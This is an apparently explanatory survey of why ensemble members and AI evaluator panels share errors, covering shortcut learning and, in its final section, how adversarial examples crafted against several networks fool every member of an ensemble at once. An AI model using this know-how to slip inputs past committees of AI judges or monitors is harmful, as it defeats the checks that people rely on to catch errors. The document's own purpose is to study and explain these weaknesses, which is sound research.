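For any q(x) below 1, the probability of a unanimous error falls to zero as the ensemble grows. In the limit, disagreement fails to reveal errors only on inputs with q(x) = 1, where every run of the training procedure gives the same wrong answer. An ensemble of five is far from this limit, and even with twenty members, most errors that 99% of runs share will be unanimous.

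The members' error rate and pairwise disagreement rate don't determine how low the floor can go. In each of the following invented patterns for questions with two answers, every member is wrong on 10% of inputs and every pair disagrees on 8%.

| Pattern of errors across runs | Floor with 2 members | With 5 | With 20 | No limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of runs wrong on one input in six | 6.0% | 1.3% | below 0.001% | 0% |
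| All runs wrong on 2% of inputs, half of runs wrong on another 16% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All runs wrong on 5% of inputs, a fifth of runs wrong on another 25% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With these pairwise figures, the floor of an unlimited ensemble can be anywhere from zero to 5.8%. The upper end comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which Germain and colleagues also used for their bound on the vote. The inequality limits the share of inputs with w(x) = 1 to at most V / (V + (1 − w)²), where V = e − w² is the variance of w(x).

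A low floor doesn't make an ensemble accurate. When 60% of runs are wrong on one input in six, the majority of a large ensemble is wrong on 16.7% of inputs, compared with 10% for a single member, even though some members dissent from every wrong answer. Vote counts on unlabelled inputs would distinguish this ensemble from one in which a fifth of the runs are wrong on a quarter of the inputs, because the votes would split differently. But finding out how many of the unanimous answers are wrong would require labels.

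### Variance without bias

The identity w = e + d/2 is a special case of the bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics. Suppose A is the right answer to x, and score each vote 1 for A and 0 for B. The average vote is 1 − w(x), which is w(x) below the right value, so the squared bias is w(x)². The variance of the votes is w(x)(1 − w(x)), which is half the probability that two members disagree. Averaged over inputs, the squared bias is e and the variance is d/2. Disagreement therefore measures the variance of the training procedure but not its bias, which is the error in the average answer that the procedure produces.

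Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend this argument to most widely used methods of estimating what a model hasn't learned. They split a model's expected loss into noise in the data, bias and variance, where bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all random seeds and all datasets that could have been drawn. Methods that measure the spread of predictions don't compare those predictions with the truth, so they don't measure bias. Some bias comes from models too simple to represent the right answer. In large neural networks, Jiménez and colleagues expect most of it to come from limited data and from regularization, the constraints that stop a network from fitting every chance pattern in its training set.

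Their demonstration trains a deep ensemble to fit a curve from noisy points. On the left, the curve changes rapidly and the points carry almost no noise, while on the right the curve is simple but the points are noisy. The ensemble's predictions were systematically wrong on the left, yet its members differed little there. Each member also estimated how noisy the data were, and on the left these estimates were far too high because they included the members' shared error.

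In this case, the shared error raised the noise estimate on the left side because training points there contradicted the predictions. Someone who looked at total uncertainty would have been cautious about that side, but would have blamed the data and seen no reason to improve the model. If the training labels agree with the mistake, or if no training point resembles the input, nothing in the data raises the noise estimate.

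A deep ensemble also misses part of the variance. Its members train on one dataset, so their predictions differ only because of their random seeds. Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten on each of twenty freshly drawn datasets, and found that both bagging and an ensemble of ten networks trained on a single dataset understated the variation among the 200.

q(x) therefore depends on what the builders of an ensemble vary. Every seed may lead to the same wrong answer on one dataset, while other datasets or pretraining runs would lead to a different answer. Varying more of the procedure can then reveal the error through disagreement, but not if every available dataset and design leads to the same mistake.

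Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with labelled test data or expert judgment. The curve is a toy problem, but they report the same effects on a real dataset. Their claim that spread can't measure bias follows from the decomposition, so it doesn't depend on either experiment. Measuring how large the bias is in a given system requires labels.

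### A formula for the floor

Liu derives a formula for the shared-error floor of a panel of language models. It describes questions and answers as follows:

- Each question has its own probability p that a member answers it correctly. These probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, with mean equal to the panel's average accuracy a. Its spread gives each pair of members the error correlation r.
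- A member that errs gives one particular shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer that no other member gives.

All M members are unanimous and wrong if they all err and all choose the shared wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1, the probability is

floor = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

Each factor in square brackets is the chance that the next member errs, given that all the previous ones did. For four members with accuracy 0.8 and error correlation 0.3, k is 2.33. The first member has a 20% chance of erring, and the conditional chances for the next three are 44%, 57% and 65%. The product is 3.3%, which is the floor if members that err on a question always give the same wrong answer (s = 1). If s is 0.6, the floor falls to 0.4%, because four wrong members would seldom all choose the same answer. If the members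 erred independently but still always gave the same wrong answer, the floor would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so correlation raises it about twentyfold in this example.

Liu estimates a, r and s from a labelled sample of questions and doesn't adjust them to fit the observed floor. On seven benchmarks, the predicted floor differed from the observed one by 0.9 percentage points on average. The error can still be large relative to the floor, as on a set of olympiad problems where the predicted floor was 2.2% and the observed floor was 4.0%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions, too few to test a prediction of about 1%.

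Those predictions use a refined version of the formula. The version with a single shared wrong answer predicted 41% on a ten-option multiple-choice test where Liu observed 14%. Wrong answers on that test were concentrated on a few options instead of one. Liu therefore measured the share of errors that fell on each popular wrong answer, s₁, s₂ and so on, and replaced sᴹ with the sum s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + …, which lowered the prediction to 15.5%.

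### Why the formula's floor goes to zero

Even with s = 1, the formula gives a floor that shrinks toward zero as members are added. In the example, it drops from 3.3% with four members to 0.7% with ten and 0.01% with a hundred. This happens because the Beta distribution allows very hard questions, but none with exactly zero probability of a right answer. Each new member therefore has some chance of answering any question correctly, and with enough members, one of them does.

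This decline doesn't bring a matching improvement in the majority's answers. On questions with two possible answers, the majority of a very large panel is still wrong about 12% of the time, and the extra members only ensure that someone dissents. Members also dissent on questions that the majority gets right. Four members all answer correctly on 56% of questions, but a hundred do so on only 14%, so a rule requiring unanimity would send nearly all the rest to a person.

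Resampling seems unlikely to fix some errors on real tests, however often it is repeated. Liu examined six questions from a graduate science test on which, according to the automatic grader, all four models on a panel had answered wrongly in the same way. Two of the answers were right, but the grader had failed to match their wording. On one of the other four questions, every model gave an energy per mole, while the reference answer gave it per gram. A fifth model that had learned the same convention would presumably have done the same.

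*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar case, in which nine models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these joint mistakes, the judges called something a contradiction when it wasn't. A shared bias toward one label would produce this pattern, though the results don't prove that a tenth judge would have made the same mistakes.

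If every model the builders could add would miss the same fraction c of questions, the floor never drops below c. Fitting the formula to a small panel can't reveal c, because four models will usually all miss a question that 95% of models miss, just as they would a question that every model misses.

### What committee size can't guarantee

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, study markets where software agents buy services from one another and a committee of AI evaluators may have to approve the work before the buyer's payment is released. Their proposition on correlated errors is that committee size alone can't certify an error rate below r × w, where r is the error correlation and w is the error rate of one evaluator.

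If we know only each evaluator's error rate, w, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, r, we can't rule out that the whole committee is wrong together in at least r × w of cases, however large it is. Suppose that with probability r, a common cause, such as a misleading source they all consult, leads every evaluator to the same verdict, which is wrong with probability w. Otherwise, they err independently, each with probability w. Each evaluator then has error rate w and each pair has error correlation r, and the common cause alone makes the whole committee wrong in r × w of cases.

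The next table compares the common-cause committee with Liu's Beta distribution. In both, members are right 80% of the time, errors have correlation 0.3, and all members who get a question wrong give the same wrong answer.

| Members | All right (Beta) | All wrong (Beta) | All right (common cause) | All wrong (common cause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 8.8% | 69% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 56% | 3.3% | 53% | 6.1% |
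| 10 | 40% | 0.7% | 32% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.01% | 24% | 6.0% |

The rows for two members are identical, so no measurement on pairs can distinguish the two committees, even with labels. At a hundred members, the common-cause committee is unanimously wrong on about one question in 17, and the other on about one in 9,000. Another committee could be slightly worse than the common-cause one, since the Chebyshev limit for these figures is 7.0%. To certify a lower floor, a builder needs labelled cases on which the whole committee has voted, or a reason to believe that no common cause exists.

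According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a committee's unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a vote with some dissent if the agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

In an invented example, ten agents each judge a proposal correctly 80% of the time, and half of all proposals are good. On good proposals their errors are independent, so all ten approve 10.7% of the time. On bad proposals their errors have correlation 0.3 through a common cause that affects every agent or none, and all ten approve 6% of the time. Unanimous approval therefore raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to only 64%. An eight-to-two vote in favour raises it above 99.9%, because the common cause never produces a split vote, and independent agents would almost never approve a bad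 proposal by that margin. If the common cause swayed most of the agents instead of all of them, the eight-to-two vote would be less reliable.

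## Why do separately trained networks learn the same misleading feature?

Separately trained networks can learn the same misleading feature because of their training data. If a spurious feature predicts most labels and is easy to learn, nearly every network will learn it, whatever the random seed. The ensemble's members then all give the same wrong answer on inputs where the feature points to it.

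### How a shortcut lowers the loss

Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, asks networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so a network can label most of them correctly from the background alone. Such a rule is called a shortcut. It fails on two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land (*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, 2026). The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land (*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, 2025).

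Training favours the shortcut because it can remove most of the loss by itself. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 training images. A network that gives each label a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.69. A network that uses only the background, and gives the label it indicates a 95% chance, has an average loss of 0.20, which is 71% lower.

Learning the background has also weakened the pressure to learn anything else. With this loss, each image pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives the wrong label. At the start, the 100 images push with a total strength of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Once the network has learned the background, 95 images push with strength 0.05 and five with strength 0.95, for a total of 9.5. The push toward learning the bird's shape has fallen by about four-fifths.

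The network can also memorize the five exceptions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks that did poorly on minority groups in new images often had perfect accuracy on those groups in the training set. When the shortcut was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity, the networks relied on it almost exclusively.

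### Why the simplest feature wins

The bird's shape would lower the loss even further than the background, but it takes more to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this trade-off by treating training as compression. To send someone the training labels, we could send a rule for predicting them, plus corrections wherever the rule's predictions are off. The total cost in bits is

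L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. A learner that minimizes this total chooses a short, imperfect rule when N is small. It switches to a longer, better rule once there are enough examples to pay for the extra length.

Suppose the shape rule is always right but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. The learner switches to the shape rule when N reaches 2,000 divided by the background rule's D.

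| How often the background matches the bird | Unexplained bits per label | Images needed before the shape rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | about 4,300 |
| 95% | 0.29 | about 7,000 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 25,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

This calculation does not depend on the random seed, so the members of a deep ensemble should all learn the same feature.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with colour as an easy but unreliable clue. They varied the size of the training dataset and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. Across all variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

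More data can also make the problem worse. In a second version of the task, small watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but there were many patterns to learn. The networks relied on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when trained on more examples.

Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from how quickly a network learns it, so "simple" means easy for that kind of network. The theory therefore predicts when networks will stop relying on colour, but it doesn't explain why colour is easy for them to learn.

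Proofs for very simple networks give part of the answer. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies a network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which either of two coordinates is enough to determine the label. A single threshold separates the classes on the first coordinate, while on the second, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. The paper proves that training puts nearly all the weight on the first coordinate and barely moves the weights on the second from their random starting values. The probability of this result approaches one as the number of input coordinates grows, so with many coordinates, almost every random seed gives the same outcome.

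*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a broader family of datasets, with any number of complex coordinates. In the limit of infinite width, and under some technical conditions, training that converges always reaches the same function, which uses only the simple coordinate, so the networks in an ensemble would never disagree. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a preference for the shortcut in another simplified setting. All of these models are far simpler than the networks used in practice.

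### One noisy feature against many clean ones

Shah and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data in which they controlled how simple and how reliable each feature was. They built each coordinate of the input in one of three ways:

- A linear coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separates the classes.
- A noisy linear coordinate does the same for most examples, but the rest get a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 that carries no information about the label.
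- A slab coordinate arranges the classes in alternating bands. With five bands, a rule needs four thresholds, and with seven it needs six.

The noisy version of the LMS-7 dataset has one noisy linear coordinate and 49 seven-band coordinates. Any one of the 49 is enough to label every example correctly. With 10% noise, the linear coordinate alone can reach only 95% accuracy, because a rule that uses it must guess on the noisy examples and gets half of them right.

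Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each size. The best networks of each size reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on new data. When the researchers shuffled the linear coordinate among the test examples, accuracy fell to chance (50%), so the networks were ignoring the other 49 coordinates. Yet networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate learned the seven-band coordinates and reached about 100%.

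Networks with different designs also learned the same misleading feature in a similar test with images. Each image showed either a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four well-known image networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, all relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time without the digit. In an ensemble, all four would presumably call a car with a one above it a truck.

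In the ensemble experiment, Shah and colleagues compared noisy LMS-7 with MS-5, a dataset made up only of five-band coordinates, all equally simple and fully predictive. They raised the noise in LMS-7 to 50% and chose training sets small enough that single networks overfitted.

| Dataset | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of ensembles | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy LMS-7 | about 75% | 75% with 3, 5 or 10 members | all used the noisy linear coordinate |
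| MS-5 | about 75% | about 15% better with 5 members, 20% better with 10 | different networks used different coordinates |

The 75% accuracy on LMS-7 is the most the linear coordinate allows, since it determines the label for half of the examples and guessing is right on half of the rest. The networks learned essentially the same boundary and misclassified the same examples. If their answers matched exactly, disagreement would be zero and the shared-error floor would be 25%, even though the other coordinates determine the correct label for all of the misclassified examples.

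The training sets were small, so this test alone doesn't show that the networks could have learned the seven-band coordinates. The earlier test with 40,000 examples provides that evidence, though at a lower noise level.

On MS-5, the random starting weights determined which of the equally simple coordinates a network used. The coordinates are independent given the label, so networks that use different ones nearly meet co-training's requirement for separate views, and their errors largely cancel. Random seeds can therefore change which of several equally easy features a network uses, but they don't change its preference for easy ones. Shah and colleagues conjecture from artificial data that ordinary ensembles improve accuracy by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape.

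### When seeds do matter

A flaw in the training data doesn't explain every such failure. The stress tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mentioned in the first section, showed that identically trained networks often fail in different ways, even though they share any flaw in the data. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in this way.

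The image experiments in that paper used 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of images from ImageNet and 51% from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

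Despite that disagreement, the networks were often wrong on the same images. They were wrong on 74% of the ObjectNet images, so by the identity in the previous section, two of them were both wrong on at least 48%. Thirty larger networks, all fine-tuned from one pretrained model, were wrong on 48% of the images and disagreed on 25%, so two of them were both wrong on at least 35%. On some of these images, the two networks gave different wrong answers, which would show up as disagreement.

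The language experiments come closer to measuring reliance on a particular shortcut. They used BERT, an early language model, with five pretraining seeds and twenty fine-tuning seeds for each. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. For many professions, the test compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model without gender stereotypes would give both pairs the same score. The gap between the two scores correlated with the real share of women in each profession, and the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although the models' test accuracy differed by only half a percentage point.

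The random seed clearly changed how strongly a model relied on the stereotype, but the correlation was positive for all 100 seeds, so every model relied on it to some degree. Models in an ensemble like this might disagree on borderline sentences while their average still leaned toward the stereotype.

The two pictures fit together once we ask what the training data determine.

| What the training data determine | Example | Do separate runs share the misleading feature? |
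|---|---|---|
| The most accurate prediction requires the feature | a skin cancer classifier that relies on a surgeon's ink marks | yes, if they are accurate |
| The feature is much simpler than the reliable one, and more data would be needed to make the reliable one worth learning | the noisy linear coordinate in LMS-7 | yes |
| Several features are equally simple and equally predictive | the coordinates of MS-5 | no, the seed chooses among them |
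| The feature helps, but accuracy hardly depends on how much a model uses it | gender stereotypes in BERT | partly, since the strength varies |

In the first row, doctors had marked lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that wasn't in the photograph. A model had to use the marks to be as accurate as possible on those images, but the marks would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had seen the patient.

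### A missing cue and a misleading cue

Ensemble members that share a shortcut can still disagree when the cue is absent. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9). In some versions of the data, a background colour or a single coloured pixel indicated the class in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested the networks on zeros, a digit absent from training, without any colour cue.

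With a strong colour cue in training, the ensemble members gave confident but conflicting answers, and mutual information came close to its maximum. Without any cue in training, confidence and disagreement varied widely between images. Wimmer and colleagues interpret the conflict as a sign that shortcuts lead networks to learn different rules.

The result is also consistent with all three members using the same rule. Suppose red always meant 1 to 3 in training, and blue meant 7 to 9. A hypothetical ensemble that uses only the colour would behave as follows.

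| Test image | Answers of the three members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| a red 2 | 1–3, 1–3, 1–3 | none, and all are right |
| a blue 2 | 7–9, 7–9, 7–9 | none, and all are wrong |
| a 2 with no colour | 4–6, 7–9, 1–3 | high |

The members learned what red and blue mean, but the training data never determined what they should answer when there is no colour, so their answers then depend on the random seed. Their disagreement can therefore reveal that the cue is missing, but a misleading cue leads them all to the same wrong answer. The experiment with zeros covers only the missing cue.

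That warning can disappear as training continues. When the coloured pixel was in every training image, the members conflicted at first but later began to agree again. Wimmer and colleagues also note that a shortcut causes no conflict if every member learns the same mapping from it. Their networks were small and their ensembles had three members, so the effect may not be the same size in larger systems.

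### Groups for which the shortcut fails

Misleading backgrounds cause much of standard training's poor performance on Waterbirds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that standard training reached only 57.3% accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. A second round of training that gave more weight to images where the background shortcut seemed to fail raised this to 80.8%, and using the true group labels raised it to 85.8%.

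These figures are for individual networks. By the limit in the previous section, two randomly drawn networks with a 42.7% error rate are both wrong on between 18% (0.427²) and 42.7% of the group. To find where Waterbirds falls in that range, researchers would have to publish each network's errors image by image.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) gives partial evidence that separately trained networks learn the same misleading feature. It sorts images into groups that appear to involve the same shortcut and scores each image's risk by its group. Across three independently trained models and five datasets, the 20% of images with the highest scores consistently had higher error rates, but the exact images in that 20% differed between models. The networks were weak on the same kinds of image, but one could be right where another was wrong, so disagreement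 between them could reveal some of these errors.

Combining networks can help some demographic groups more than others. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays and combined them in groups of ten. In judging from a photograph whether someone was young or old, the ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than its average member, but the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases identified widened by 1.7 points. The researchers found that the members' predictions differed more for some groups than others. This could explain the uneven gains, because averaging helps less when the members make the same errors.

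*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, 2023) had reported that ensembles of networks with the same design especially help the groups with the highest error rates. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that most of those groups were object classes, such as the hardest ones to classify, whereas their own groups were defined by age, gender and race. Both results can hold, because a class can be hard for reasons that vary between training runs. Neither study selected groups by whether a shortcut fails on them, so both provide only indirect evidence about Waterbirds.

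### Language models that differ by seed

Seeds have a similar, partial effect on current language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. Some biases were stable across seeds, while others ranged from almost none with one seed to large with another. But the average over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model. Averaging three such models would therefore reduce the seed's effect and leave the bias they share.

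In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much a second seed adds to a panel of language models that judge which of two answers is better. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model twice with reinforcement learning, changing only the seed. The error correlation between the two resulting judges was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between judges built from different models. Adding the second seed raised the panel's effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. The correlation is well below 1, so changing the seed did change many of the errors. The experiment doesn't identify which errors came from shortcuts, and both judges inherited whatever their shared pretrained model had learned.

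## Why can one altered input fool every member at once?

The background shortcut in the previous section fails when a photograph happens to show a landbird over water. An attacker can cause a wrong answer without such a photograph by making many tiny changes to an image's pixels. The altered image is called an adversarial example, an input that a network misclassifies even though it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made to fool.

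When fooled members give different wrong answers, their disagreement still reveals a problem, but that signal is missing when they all give the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) call these outcomes "different mistakes" and "same mistakes" in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. With only two classes, models fooled by the same input always make the same mistake.

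A low shared-error floor on ordinary test images is little protection, because an attacker searches for unanimous errors instead of drawing inputs at random.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the small effects then push the total in one direction, and it changes by

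ε × m × n,

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. For an image with 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value, the total moves by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also report that averaging several models does little to reduce this vulnerability.

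### The same mistake effect

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how often five networks trained on ImageNet (GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers) give the same wrong label. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, altered each one to fool a single network, and tested the altered photographs on the other four.

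The alterations had a typical size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. The other networks were right on only 5% to 39% of the altered images, while every network was right on at least 66% of images with random noise of about the same size. Alterations of size 1 to 2 fooled their intended network but rarely the others, which were right on 84% to 100% of the images, so disagreement among the networks would have flagged most of these smallest attacks.

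The next table covers the images altered to fool VGG-16. For each pair of networks, it shows how often both gave the same wrong label when both misclassified an image.

| | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 29% | 30% | 19% | 13% |
| ResNet-101 | | 40% | 18% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | | | 23% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | | | | 17% |

Liu and colleagues named this the same mistake effect and credited Goodfellow and colleagues with first reporting it, on data with ten classes. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, so the percentages are far above chance. Some labels were popular with several networks ("jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of their answers), but the most common ones would produce matches by chance only about 2% of the time.

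Even so, in most of the joint errors in the table, the networks gave different wrong labels. The published percentages imply that ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet were both wrong on 78 of the 100 images but gave the same wrong label on only ten. All five networks could therefore have agreed on a wrong label for at most ten images, and checking for disagreement would have flagged at least 90.

That changes when the attacker aims at several networks at once. Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label for each photograph and looked for an alteration that made the averaged output of four networks give that label. When the four were VGG-16 and the ResNets, each gave the chosen label on 83% to 99% of the images. Even if no two networks failed on the same image, all four must have given it together on at least 59%. These alterations were larger, typically about 30 in size.

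GoogLeNet, which this attack had not used, gave the chosen label on only 11% of the images. When Liu and colleagues left out each of the other networks in turn, the omitted network gave the chosen label on between 24% and 46% of the images. A member unknown to the attacker would therefore have exposed more than half of these attacks. It would have exposed a larger share of attacks built on a single network, because the other networks gave the chosen label on at most 4% of those images.

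The five networks had different designs, but ensemble members often differ only in their random seeds. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested such a pair, two copies of one network with different starting weights and a different order of examples. It found signs that the attacks best at fooling the network they were made for transfer worst to others, perhaps because they exploit quirks of that one network.

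### Boundaries that lie close together

One altered input may fool several models because they draw nearly the same boundaries between classes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), using a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network trained on handwritten digits. Starting from a digit, they moved in a fixed direction until one model's answer changed, then measured the distance to another model's boundary in the same direction.

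In the direction of an attack on a neural network, the boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the two models' boundaries were 0.32 units apart. An alteration of about 2 units would therefore typically be enough to fool both, and the attacks used 5. For most pairs of models, the gap was also smaller than the distance to the boundary in random directions and in the direction of a digit from another class. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps when the attack was aimed at it.

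An attacker also has many directions to choose from, because an alteration only has to point partly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For each digit, Tramèr and colleagues looked for directions at right angles to one another that each fooled a simple network. On average they found 44, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the 44 fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time.

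Convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, shared much less. Tramèr and colleagues found 15 directions for one such network, but only two transferred to a second. Random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

Part of this similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took models trained to distinguish 3s from 7s and shifted each image toward the other digit, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This shift uses no information about any model, yet it lowered the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39% and that of a simple neural network from 99.3% to 43%. The two models must both have been wrong on at least 18% of the images, and with only two classes, they gave the same wrong answer each time. The convolutional network remained more accurate, at 76%.

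Liu and colleagues found that boundaries lined up well among their ImageNet networks too, but the directions in which the loss rose fastest were nearly at right angles from one network to another. That counts against the simplest version of the linear explanation, in which the networks learn similar weights and so can be attacked in the same direction. A large enough alteration can still cross several boundaries if its direction isn't the best one for every network.

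### Patterns that people can't see

Close boundaries don't explain why two networks would both mistake a cat for a dog rather than for something else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that photographs contain patterns that help predict the class but are too faint for people to notice.

They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust when that average stays positive even after an attacker alters each image, within a set limit, to make the feature as misleading as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust, so it predicts the class in ordinary images, but a small alteration can reverse its prediction.

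To test whether such features carry real information, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and alter it slightly until a standard network calls it a dog.
2. Label the altered image "dog", although it still looks like a cat.
3. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When the wrong labels were random, the new network was right on 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It still got 43.7% right in a harder version, where all images of a class received the same wrong label, so relying on the visible features would give the wrong answer. The faint patterns that made the first network answer "dog" must therefore also occur in real photographs of dogs.

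This would explain why the members make the same mistake. If they have all learned the faint dog pattern, adding it to a cat image leads them all to answer "dog". Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by images altered for the original network.

Some adversarial examples don't fool every member. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These alterations exploit a quirk of one network, so disagreement among an ensemble's members would reveal them.

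How widely networks share these patterns is also in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained with labels to networks trained in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. It concludes that non-robust features are useful only within one type of training and that adversarial examples hardly transfer between types. If so, an ensemble would gain more from varying the training objective than from varying the seed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) points to a limit on that gain. Images altered to fool a network slightly resistant to attack transferred somewhat better than those altered to fool an ordinary network, which suggests that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones.

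People may be vulnerable to some of the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested images altered to fool many models at once and found that the images also influenced people who saw them only briefly. A reviewer who glances at an image is therefore not a fully independent check on the ensemble.

### When transfer produces the same mistake

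Waseda and colleagues counted how often two networks made the same mistake or different mistakes on attacked images from three ten-class datasets. They included only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the targeted network afterward. When the attack also fooled the other network, both networks usually gave the same wrong answer. The more similar two networks were, the more often an attack on one fooled the other, and the rate of same mistakes rose almost exactly in step.

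An altered image can fool two networks into different wrong answers, even when they have the same design and starting weights. On one dataset, this happened with about 20% of the images that fooled one of the networks. Larger alterations made the networks give the same wrong answer more often but did not make them give different wrong answers less often.

As in the ImageNet experiment, attacking several networks made the mistakes more alike. Waseda and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in two ways, once to make a ResNet-18 give a chosen wrong label and once to make both the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 give it. They then tested the images on a VGG-16, which neither attack had used.

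| Attack aimed at | ResNet-18 not fooled | VGG-16 still right | VGG-16 wrong in a different way | VGG-16 wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

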